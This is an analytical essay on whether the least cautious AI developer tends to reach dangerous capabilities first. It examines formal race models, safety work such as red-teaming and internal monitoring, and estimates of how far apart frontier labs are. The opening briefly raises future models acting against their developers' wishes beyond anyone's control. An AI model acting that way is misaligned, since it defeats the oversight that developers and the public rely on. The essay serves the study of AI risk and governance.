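# Does cutting safety corners make an AI developer faster at the frontier?

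## The claim that the least cautious developer gets there first

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compete to build the world's most capable AI models. Future models might help a novice make a biological weapon, or act against their developers' wishes in ways that nobody can stop. How dangerous they are depends partly on the developer. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well the developer can see what happens inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong.

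Safety precautions take effort, and often time. People therefore often argue that in a race between AI developers, the one that takes the fewest precautions will tend to finish first, so the most powerful models will come from the least careful developer.

A frontier developer (or lab) is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability so far reached. The selection claim is that the least cautious developer tends to reach a dangerous capability first because it is the least cautious. This requires that carelessness put the winner ahead, not just that the winner was careless. One way to check is to imagine the same developer with the same staff, computers and starting date, but with the precautions its rivals took. If it still comes first, the selection claim does not explain its win.

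Who gets there first may also depend on the capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, describes some fairly concrete thresholds. One is a model that can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical or biological weapons. Another is a model that automates AI research. Anthropic would consider that threshold crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress ran at double its earlier rate and automation was a plausible reason.

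### From pretraining to public release

A frontier model takes many months to make. Researchers first test designs and training methods on small models, while other staff gather data and secure chips for the main run. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. In it, the model learns from a very large body of data, mainly by predicting the next piece of a text. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers show it examples of good answers, reward it for solving problems and discourage harmful behaviour.

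Testers then measure what the model can do and how it misbehaves. Around this time the company's staff often start to use it, for instance to write code or run experiments for its successor. This use inside the company, which often comes before or instead of public release, is called internal deployment. Release tends to happen in steps, first to selected customers and later to everyone. The stages overlap a good deal, because testers examine half-trained versions and work on the next model usually begins before the current one is out.

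### Safety work, cutting corners and speed cost

Safety work is anything a developer does to make a model or its development less likely to cause serious harm. It happens at every stage. Most of the measures below appear in Anthropic's policy.

| Kind of safety work | What it involves | When it mostly happens |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Training the model to act as its developers intend | Post-training |
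| Testing | Measuring dangerous abilities, attacking the model's safeguards on purpose ("red-teaming"), studying its inner workings | During and after training |
| Safeguards on use | Filters that screen requests and answers, access rules, payments to outsiders who find ways around them | At release and afterwards |
| Security | Protecting the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, from theft | From pretraining onwards |
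| Internal monitoring | Keeping logs of AI development, reviewing code, limiting what models can touch | Internal deployment |
| Reporting and review | Writing risk reports and letting outside experts examine them | At intervals, often around a release |

Cutting corners means skipping or shortening safety work that the developer or its peers would otherwise consider necessary. A lab does not cut corners if it drops a test everyone considers useless, or if it finds a way to run a needed test in half the time without making it less thorough.

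The delay caused by safety work is the calendar time by which it postpones a stated milestone. Staff hours don't measure this, because a hundred engineers can build filters during pretraining without postponing anything. The delay also depends on the milestone chosen. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's announcement that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment. The pause could delay a later capability by less than it delays the start of pretraining, because researchers can use the wait to improve the training method.

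### The five premises

Spelled out, the selection claim rests on five premises:

1. Frontier developers differ in caution.
2. The precautions that the least cautious developer omits would have taken calendar time.
3. The time it saves is large beside other differences between developers, such as compute (computing power), talent and starting date.
4. Carelessness does not bring slowness of another kind.
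5. No penalty arrives early enough to cancel the gain.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a careful developer reaches the capability in month 24, including two months of safety work. A rival that matches it in everything except the safety work arrives in month 22 and wins. If the rival starts three months later, it arrives in month 25 and loses, because skipping the safety work saved only two months. Even with the same starting date, the rival loses if its careless habits ruin a training run that takes three months to repeat, or if a regulator stops its work for three months in month 20. A stop ordered in month 23 would come too late to change who arrived first.

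The easiest premise to accept is that developers differ in caution, although the available counts don't directly measure how much the leading ones differ. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, reports in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic published the first safety framework of its kind in September 2023 and that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. Companies with similar frameworks can still differ widely in practice. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on human-level general AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But the selection claim depends on variation among the few developers near the front, and a reckless group with no chance of winning is little evidence about them.

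The size of the saving is harder to judge. It should be compared with the spread of arrival times, which is the standard deviation, in months, of when developers would reach the same capability if all were equally cautious. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If that is right, weeks can matter. But his comparison should not be accepted uncritically, because the observed gaps already include any delays caused by each company's caution, and because he was describing a sacrifice by his own company.

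The last two premises both concern ways a careless developer might lose the time it saved. Bad engineering slows work inside the company, whether or not anyone outside notices. Penalties from accidents, customers, courts and regulators affect who gets there first only if they slow the developer before it reaches the milestone. For example, a lawsuit that ends two years after the milestone may ruin the winner without changing the order in which developers reached it.

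### Who has made the claim

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gave the idea an early mathematical form in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). They wrote that "teams of AI designers can get ahead by skimping on safety", and modelled each team's score as its capability minus its level of safety. They assumed this trade-off and worked out its consequences, but did not measure it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the same idea a wider audience in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A 2015 reading-group post on the book, *Superintelligence 28*, quotes his proposal to model each team's performance as its capability minus a penalty for its precautions. The model therefore guarantees that, among equally capable teams, the one with the fewest precautions wins. But the post points out that precautions must also benefit the team that takes them, or nobody would take any, even without competitors. A team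 that ignores safety may win a world that is worth nothing, so even a selfish team has some reason to be careful.

Later authors have mostly assumed that developers can trade safety for speed. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing involves a willingness to give up some safety for competitive advantage, and cites five earlier works in support, the oldest being the 2016 journal version of *Racing to the Precipice*. This is weaker than the claim that the least cautious developer gets there first, because a developer can give up safety believing that it will go faster and gain very little speed.

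Anthropic, a frontier developer, has also come close to making this claim. Explaining why it no longer promises to meet its strictest standards alone, it writes in its policy that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this has not yet happened. A developer that stops altogether will fall behind almost anyone who continues. The selection claim covers a harder case, in which all developers keep going but some take more precautions than others.

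Rendall and his co-authors gave the most direct recent wording of this claim in October 2026: "Those prepared to throw safety out the window may get to ASI first." (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.) They also write that developing general AI without regard for safety is "faster and easier" than developing it safely. Their main subject is rivalry between the United States and China. They hedge the first claim with "may", and they support both claims with earlier arguments, not figures on development times.

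### Neighbouring claims

The claim that the least cautious developer tends to be first is much weaker than the claim that it will be first. Suppose five equal developers each have a 20% chance of winning, and cutting corners raises one developer's chance to 30% (these numbers are also invented). The selection claim is then true, because carelessness has made that developer the most likely winner. But a more careful developer still wins 70% of the time, so the result of one race is weak evidence for or against the claim.

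People also confuse the selection claim with the race to the bottom, in which every competitor lowers its precautions because the others do. The race to the bottom concerns how cautious everyone becomes, while the selection claim concerns who wins, and either can occur without the other. If all developers drop the same tests, the order in which they finish need not change. In one version of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, competition lowers safety and the most capable team still always wins. If instead each developer has fixed habits and ignores its rivals, the most careless can win without anyone lowering their standards. A careful lab that refuses to cut precautions when its rivals do resists the race to the bottom, but if the selection claim is right, it also makes its own defeat more likely.

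Falling behind can also make a developer less cautious. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race chose between Safe and Unsafe development, and those who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe. If companies behave like this, the least cautious lab will often be one that is behind. The experiment cannot settle whether cutting corners is faster, because it was designed so that the Unsafe option was faster.

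Rendall and his co-authors also mention the "unilateralist's curse". When several parties can each take a risky step and disagree about its safety, the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone. This can happen even if precautions don't slow down those who stay in the race, because it requires only that one party goes ahead while the others hold back.

### Three test cases

Suppose a careless lab leads because it has ten times the compute of any other lab. It is the least cautious and it comes first, but if it would still have led with its rivals' precautions, it is not an example of the selection claim. It would be an example only if the lead it got from compute were smaller than the time it saved by cutting corners.

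In a race to the bottom, a cautious leader may lower its standards under pressure and stay in front. Cutting corners may have made it fast enough to win, but the least cautious developer has not won if a rival is still more careless. Anthropic's policy changes are a partial parallel. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The 2026 version separates what the company will do regardless of others from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot follow alone. GovAI thought it better, on balance, to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments the company would not follow in practice. These are changes to Anthropic's promises, and its actual precautions can change differently. For example, it delayed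 pretraining for safety reasons later in 2026.

A lab that skips its release tests but finishes training last may well release first, if its rivals spend longer on testing than it lagged behind them in training. It still hasn't reached the dangerous capability first, because its rivals' models already had that capability during testing. Anyone who makes the selection claim should therefore specify the milestone. Testing a model before public release delays the release but perhaps not training, unless the developer's own researchers also have to wait before using the model to build the next one.

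### Lines of doubt

People have doubted this claim almost since it was first made. In remarks reproduced in *Superintelligence 28*, Miles Brundage questioned whether safety and capability are separate enough in practice for the simple race model to fit, and suggested that progress on each might even help the other.

Much safety work may cause no delay because it can run alongside other work. Differences in compute, talent and luck may be so large that saving a few weeks seldom changes which developer gets there first. Organisations that are careless about safety may also be careless in their engineering. Accidents or unreliable models may delay a developer more than the precautions it skipped would have. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists liability and coordination among the things that can keep competition from reducing safety. Customers and recruits may favour careful companies,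 as Amodei hopes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he describes a "race to the top".

The case that safety work helps a developer compete looks stronger for some kinds of safety work than for others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that a firm that stopped its models from presenting fabrications as fact would gain a substantial competitive advantage, because unreliability keeps customers from using AI where the stakes are high. Work to prevent rare catastrophes doesn't bring such a dependable reward. A developer could therefore have good commercial reasons to make its models reliable and still save time by neglecting the precautions that matter most for a dangerous capability.

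## What formal models of AI races say about who wins

Game theory offers one way to examine the selection claim. A modeller writes down what each developer wants and the drawbacks of each choice, then works out what self-interested developers would do. The approach comes from economists' models of patent races, and Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) still builds on them. Nearly all the AI models are built on the assumption that safety slows developers down. They can show whether the least cautious developer would win if so. In the best-known model, the most capable developer wins instead.

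### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losing teams' precautions don't affect that probability.

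A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The upper limit on skill, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score. If µ is 10, that gain seldom makes up for a lack of skill. If µ is below 1, a team with no precautions beats a fully safe team every time.

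Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The answer depends on what the teams know:

| What each team knows | Safety in equilibrium | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | µ/(en) for every team | 1 − µ/(en) |
| Only its own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − µn/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] |
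| Everyone's capability | Δ/e for the top team, where Δ is its lead over the next | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] |

These formulas hold while µ is small enough that safety stays below its maximum of 1. When µ is larger, some or all teams choose maximum safety and the risk falls further.

The case without any information shows where such a formula comes from. Suppose a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing to a rival, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team also adds risk in the races it would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n. The expected gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en).

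The most capable team wins in all three cases. When teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, they all choose the same level of safety, and subtracting the same number from every capability leaves the order unchanged. When teams know only their own capability, stronger teams choose more safety because they will probably win anyway, while weak teams have little hope unless they take risks. Safety rises more slowly than capability, so the strongest team still has the highest score and wins despite being the most cautious.

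When everyone's capability is public, the leader keeps just enough safety that the runner-up cannot gain by undercutting it. For two teams, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that the runner-up's safety is 1 − e times the leader's, where e is the enmity between the teams. At the highest enmity, the runner-up takes no precautions and still loses.

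### A worked example, and what it leaves out

When there are two teams, each knows only its own capability, and e and µ both equal 1, the formula becomes s(x) = x/2. For example, teams with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 choose safety levels of 0.4 and 0.2. Their scores are then 0.4 and 0.2, so the team with the higher safety level wins.

The more careful team wins, but its AI still has a 60% chance of causing a disaster. Averaged over all possible draws, the probability of disaster is 2/3, because the stronger of two random teams has an average capability of 2/3 and therefore an average safety of 1/3. Competition creates a race to the bottom that makes both teams dangerous, but it doesn't favor the more careless one.

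If the weaker team is replaced by one that has a capability of 0.5 and takes no precautions, the new team scores 0.5 and beats the stronger team's 0.4. Had it followed the same rule as its rival, it would have chosen a safety level of 0.25, scored 0.25 and lost. Skipping precautions therefore changes the winner, as the selection claim requires, and also makes a disaster certain.

The new team differs in that it doesn't follow the rule the model sets for every team. Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity and the same dislike of disaster, so only capability can make one team more careful than another. They mention different enmities as a possible refinement but don't develop the idea. The selection claim holds only if teams differ in caution for some reason other than capability, such as one team not believing in the danger.

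Even then, skill can outweigh carelessness. Suppose one team is always fully safe and the other always takes no precautions, and chance draws their capabilities as before. The careless team wins every time if µ is 1, 87.5% of the time if µ is 2, and 59.5% of the time if µ is 10. With equal caution it would have won half of the races. (These percentages follow from the scoring rule and involve no data about real developers.)

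The stronger team in the example might also respond if it knew its rival's strategy. By lowering its safety from 0.4 to just under 0.3, it would score slightly more than 0.5 and win. A reckless rival therefore wins most easily when other teams don't anticipate its recklessness, or when they refuse to lower their own safety standards.

The forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* examines whether a player should move resources from safety to capability when its rival is likely to win and likely to produce an unsafe AI. In its model, as the player does this, its chance of winning rises steadily towards one half, and its chance of producing a safe AI falls steadily towards the rival's. A reader corrected the original calculation, and the post's author accepted the correction. The corrected result is that a player that would be equally happy with a safe AI from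 either side should shift resources to capability only if its chance of winning is below one quarter. A player with better odds does more good by staying careful, even though it will lose more often.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) also lets players differ in caution, through their beliefs about how much safety a given amount of effort produces, but it examines which player a government should subsidise. It finds that helping the more safety-conscious player raises overall safety if the other player is sufficiently unconcerned about safety.

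### Adding luck

In the Armstrong model, the player with the highest score wins, however small the lead. The forum post compares this to a cliff, because a player who is slightly behind can gain the whole prize by giving up a tiny amount of safety. Players therefore always have an incentive to give up a little more. In real research, luck would often let a lab with a slightly lower score win.

Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to a version of the model in which two states race for a dangerous technology. The odds that a state wins are exp(m × its lead in score), where m is what they call the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0, each state has an even chance of winning, and as m approaches infinity, the model becomes the same as Armstrong's. At m = 6, a lead of 0.2 gives about a 77% chance of winning.

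In the model, when each state knows only its own capability, the less capable state is also less careful. It sometimes wins with luck, and its carelessness helps a little by raising its score. But the more capable state still has the higher score and is more likely to win.

Luck also weakens the reason to cut corners, because giving up safety for a better score does little to improve the odds of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when states know only their own capability, or not even that, the risk of disaster rises with decisiveness unless the risk is zero. As decisiveness (m) approaches 0, both states choose the greatest possible safety.

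They illustrate this with the first atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results on fission openly. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer how to build one, and the project later went ahead with its first test despite Edward Teller's fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. This history fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by 1942, which would have made its scientists hurry anyway.

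Luck also changes the effect of information. Armstrong and colleagues found that, at the highest enmity, knowing rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous than knowing only one's own. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example (µ = 1.44 and enmity 0.9), this holds only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, where luck matters more, public knowledge makes the race safer, because states that discover a wide gap between them compete less, and this outweighs the danger from states that discover they are close.

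### Models in which unsafe teams move faster

In a separate family of models, careless teams have an advantage by definition. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes a race of W rounds for a large final prize B, with a smaller benefit b in every round. A team can play Safe, which lowers its payoff and moves it forward at speed 1, or Unsafe, which avoids that loss and moves it forward at speed s. Han and colleagues assume that s is greater than 1 because following precautions takes time and effort. With s = 1.5, a safe team needs 100 rounds to finish a race that an unsafe team finishes in 67.

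A team that always plays Unsafe has a setback with probability p_r and loses everything it has earned. A team that plays Unsafe half of the time runs half that risk. In the main version of the model, a setback harms only the team that played Unsafe.

Successful strategies spread because teams copy them. Some teams are always safe, some are always unsafe, and conditional teams start safe and then repeat their opponent's last move.

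If the final prize is close and dwarfs the income from each round, two thresholds govern the result. Both follow from a comparison of average payoffs per round:

- Two safe teams share the prize and earn B/(2W) each. Two unsafe teams get there s times as fast but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p_r, so each earns (1 − p_r)sB/(2W). Safety is better for both when p_r is above 1 − 1/s.
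- An unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, and the safe team gets almost nothing. Counting meetings with both kinds of opponent, safe play spreads only when p_r is above 1 − 1/(3s).

With s = 1.5, the thresholds for the risk of a setback are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, unsafe play takes over and leaves all the teams better off than safe play would. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe play still takes over, even though all the teams would be better off being safe. Above 78%, safe play takes over.

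According to the paper's abstract, when the prize is near, "those who completely ignore the safety precautions are bound to win the race". This follows directly from setting s above 1, which makes the unsafe team faster. The two teams are otherwise identical, so nothing could offset its lead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which used human players, also fixed the unsafe speed, at 1.5.

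The setback doesn't slow the careless team either. The team loses its winnings but still finishes after W/s rounds, and its safe rival does not receive the prize. Han and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe behaviour might lengthen the race and leave this for later work. Their model is therefore useful for studying when carelessness is advantageous, but it assumes most of the selection claim's premises.

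In the model, a team can also be faster yet do worse overall. When the prize is very distant, income from each round matters more, and safe and conditionally safe teams come to dominate unless the risk of a setback or of being found out is small. An unsafe team would still reach the end of the race sooner, but fewer teams would imitate it.

### A reckless player that sets the pace for everyone

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), careless players have a great deal of influence but no better chance of winning. N players each develop their own version of a technology and choose how loosely to restrain it. A looser version is more powerful, but beyond some unknown point it causes a catastrophe for everyone. That risk depends only on the loosest version. If no catastrophe happens, the players compete, and more powerful versions are more likely to win.

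In this model, the least cautious player sets the overall risk. Any stricter player can improve its chance of winning by loosening its restraint slightly, without raising that risk, so it keeps loosening until it matches the least cautious one. In any equilibrium where players don't choose at random, all of them are equally reckless, even if some care much more about winning than others.

A given level of restraint is stable only if the player that values winning most, relative to avoiding catastrophe, doesn't want to break it. Having no restraint is always stable, because one player's precautions are useless when the others take none. If small differences in power are decisive enough, having no restraint is the only stable outcome, even when every player fears catastrophe far more than it values victory.

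Anthropic's warning that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace fits this model well, but the selection claim does not. Everyone matches the most reckless player, so each of the N players wins with probability 1/N. Polborn also models how powerful each technology is, not when it arrives, so "winning" here means profiting most from AI that several developers already have.

The exact matching holds only if loosening is free. Polborn notes that if greater power also requires costly investment, players who value winning much less than the others may hold back. The others would then win more often than their share, and something like the selection claim would hold again.

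### When firms race and when they slow down

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether two profit-seeking firms could slow down without a government forcing them to. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents alignment research or society's preparedness, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. When the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The race has no finish line. Firms cannot invest in safety, so they can be cautious only by going slower.

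A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's rises, with α larger than β. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant disaster rate that would make racing forever, starting at the threshold, exactly as profitable as it is under the model's actual risk. They compare two strategies. Under "racing", firms always go at full speed. Under "pacing", firms that are level with each other and at the threshold advance only as fast as safety does, and a firm that is behind races to catch up while the leader may wait for it. The outcome depends on the hazard:

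- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race and cannot sustain permanent pacing. Either firm could do better by racing, whatever its rival did.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Which one occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. Even against a rival that always races, a leader gains by slowing down for a while.

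In one example, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard of 0.9 lies between them. One firm has a small lead. If it slows to the pace of safety and the other firm is willing to do the same after catching up, both continue safely. If the other firm will race regardless, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit by slowing down until the other firm catches up. It earns slightly more, 0.3448, by racing at once, so the race continues.

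These results concern how fast both firms go. The firms are identical, and if they start level, neither gets ahead, whether they race or pace themselves. A firm gains an advantage by going faster than its rival only when the rival cannot see it doing so.

Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival doesn't know about the capability. A firm that secretly races through a delay of length L gains a lead of (1 − g)L. If g is 1/2 and the delay is six months, the lead is three months of full-speed development. The rival starts racing too when it finds out, but it can no longer close the gap.

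This is the closest their model comes to the selection claim, because the firm that broke ranks would stay ahead by doing so. But a rival that foresees the temptation won't go slowly in the first place. At low risk, the firms can't sustain pacing, however short the delay. At intermediate risk, they can sustain it only if the delay is short enough. Otherwise both race and neither gets the secret lead. At high risk, they can sustain pacing whatever the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as the research organisation METR, could in effect shorten the delay by revealing what each company has built.

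Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that a first-mover advantage can make firms deploy too early, but that firms may also delay deployment to learn from their rivals' experience.

### Why the models disagree about extra competitors

The models give conflicting answers about whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) concludes that they do. In its model, firms divide their resources between safety and speed in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of intellectual tasks. When the industry's total resources stay the same but are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

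They also find that firms expect to benefit from reaching AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms still race, even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but below the critical level it can also reduce the danger, because firms spend some of those resources on safety.

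Polborn's own 2025 model gives the opposite answer. There, two competitors are the worst case and additional ones make everybody more careful, provided that the most reckless player would not value victory more than it fears catastrophe. The published formulas show how far apart the results are:

| Model and assumptions | Risk with 2 competitors | Risk with 5 competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, no information, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 80% |
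| Armstrong and colleagues, own capability known, e = 1, µ = 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Armstrong and colleagues, own capability known, e = 0.5, µ = 4 | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Polborn, prize worth a tenth of the loss from catastrophe, power moderately decisive | 6.7% | 4.5% |
| Polborn, same prize, power ten times as decisive | 42% | 32% |

The absolute numbers mean little, since the modellers chose the inputs for convenience. Polborn's numbers are also for the safest equilibrium, and the risk rises steadily as restraint loosens. But the direction of change has a clear explanation. It depends mostly on who can cause the disaster.

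In the Armstrong model, only the winning team can cause a disaster, so a team's carelessness harms it only in the races it wins. If the teams are equal, each wins half the races when there are two teams and a fifth when there are five. A team therefore loses less by being careless when it has more rivals. When teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', adding rivals doesn't change how much a team improves its chance of winning by cutting safety, so it cuts more.

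In Polborn's model, any player can cause the catastrophe, including one that would have lost. A player that loosens its restraint bears nearly the same extra risk however many rivals it has. The benefit shrinks as the number of rivals grows, because a slightly more powerful technology is then less likely to change who wins. With N players, the benefit is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two players and 0.16 for five.

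The third row of the table has another cause. When skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take risks. Adding teams to the race makes it less likely that the strongest one is weak.

In Han and colleagues' model, adding competitors again increases the danger, for a reason closer to the selection claim. A larger group is more likely to contain at least one team that always plays Unsafe, and that team wins, so the danger rises even if no team becomes less careful.

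Which assumption fits AI depends on the capability. Several companies already offer comparable AI systems at the same time, as in Polborn's model, and a careless company slightly behind the others could still cause great harm. Armstrong's assumption better fits a capability so powerful that the first developer to reach it would determine the outcome. Han and colleagues' argument applies to either situation, but only if the extra careless team is nearly as capable as the rest. In their model all teams are equally capable, so any lead is enough to win.

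## How much time a developer must save to change the order of arrival

In Han and colleagues' model, luck has no effect on how fast a team moves, but real AI development involves a good deal of it. A training run may fail, a new method may work better than expected, or a shipment of chips may arrive two months late. A lab that saves two weeks by cutting corners on safety can lose them to one failed training run.

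Whether a time saving changes the order of arrival depends on how far apart labs would otherwise reach a capability. Saving two weeks will often decide the order if equally cautious labs would arrive within days of each other, but it will almost never matter if they would arrive a year apart.

### Time saved divided by the spread

Suppose several labs differ only in luck. Their arrival times are independent and follow the same normal distribution (a bell curve), with the same average and standard deviation. One lab then cuts corners and arrives a fixed amount of time earlier than it otherwise would have. The table gives its chance of coming first. The numbers are illustrative and don't use data about real labs.

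| Time saved, as a share of the spread | Two labs | Three labs | Five labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 33% | 20% |
| One tenth | 53% | 36% | 22% |
| Half | 64% | 48% | 33% |
| The full spread | 76% | 63% | 49% |
| Twice the spread | 92% | 87% | 79% |

The effect on the order of arrival depends only on the ratio of the time saved to the spread. Saving one week when the spread is two weeks has the same effect as saving six months when the spread is a year.

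With five labs, the careless lab arrives first only if all four rivals arrive later. For each possible arrival date for the careless lab, every rival has the same chance of arriving later. The rivals' arrival dates are independent, so the chance that all four arrive later is one rival's chance raised to the fourth power. The figure in the table is the average of this result over all possible dates, weighted by how likely each date is.

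For example, suppose the careless lab saves half a spread and has average luck. Each rival then has a 69% chance of arriving later, and the chance that all four do is 0.69⁴, or 23%. The lab's chance of arriving first averaged over all its possible arrival dates is higher, at 33%, because good luck adds more to its chance than equally bad luck takes away.

With two labs, the difference between their independent arrival times has a standard deviation √2 (about 1.41) times the spread. A head start of one spread is therefore 0.71 standard deviations of that difference, which gives the lab that is ahead a 76% chance of arriving first.

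The table also shows how often carelessness changes the winner. A lab that would have won while taking the same precautions as its rivals still wins when it saves time, so any increase in its chance of winning comes from races it would otherwise have lost. With five labs and a saving of half the spread, the careless lab wins a third of races. It would have won about three fifths of those anyway, so carelessness changes the winner in a little over 13% of all races. Most of the careless lab's wins are due to carelessness only when the saving exceeds about 0.7 of the spread.

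In this model, any saving makes the careless lab more likely to win than any other single lab, which is enough for a weak reading of the selection claim. A stronger reading, that the careless lab is more likely to win than its four rivals combined, requires a saving slightly larger than a full spread.

Cutting corners might also make a lab's arrival date less predictable, if it sometimes saves time and sometimes causes a failure that delays the lab. This can make the lab more likely to arrive first even if cutting corners saves no time on average. If five labs have the same average arrival date but one has a spread one and a half times as large as the others', that lab arrives first about 27% of the time, compared with 20% if all five had the same spread. It is also more likely than the others to arrive last.

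### How far apart the leading developers are

Nobody can observe the spread directly, because no lab has run the same race several times. The best public evidence comes from benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models from different companies and dates. In a September 2026 analysis, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, one point corresponds to a little under a month of progress.

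Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave the scores as they stood on 23 October:

| Company | Best model on the index | Score | Lag behind the top score at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 169 | None |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 169 | None |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Argon | 166 | 2.6 months |

The standard deviation of these three scores is 1.7 points, or about a month and a half of progress.

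A few weeks later, on 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades*), which set a record of 174. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) noted that this was above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Measured in index points, Anthropic had a lead of more than four months, but it lasted eight days. By 17 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tied with Fable 5.2. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes them as the two models at the top of the index.

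Both figures are accurate, but they measure different things. A company's best public score stays flat between releases and then jumps, so a comparison on any one day partly reflects who released a model most recently. For example, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 157 in early September, about ten months behind the 169 of October's leaders. Gemini 4 Argon, released to the public on 13 October, was less than three months behind them. Google's researchers did not make seven months of extra progress in six weeks, so part of the change came from release timing. The time between two companies reaching the same score is closer to the measure needed to test the selection claim, although a single interval of eight days is weak evidence of the usual interval.

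StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as saying that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart." This gives a similar estimate if we put numbers on "rarely" and "a few." If "rarely" means one time in ten and "a few" means three months, the spread that would produce such gaps between two labs is about 1.3 months. If "a few" means five months, the spread is about 2.1 months.

A spread of one to two months among the three leading US companies therefore seems a reasonable estimate. It rests on only three companies and a few months of data, and a true figure of four months would not be surprising. The table shows what different savings would be worth to one of three otherwise equal labs:

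| Time saved | Spread of one month | Spread of two months | Spread of four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 40% | 37% | 35% |
| One month | 63% | 48% | 41% |
| Two months | 87% | 63% | 48% |

With no saving, the lab's chance would be 33%. These results are fairly favourable to the selection claim. The leading companies are close enough together that saving a month would matter a lot, and saving even a week would matter slightly.

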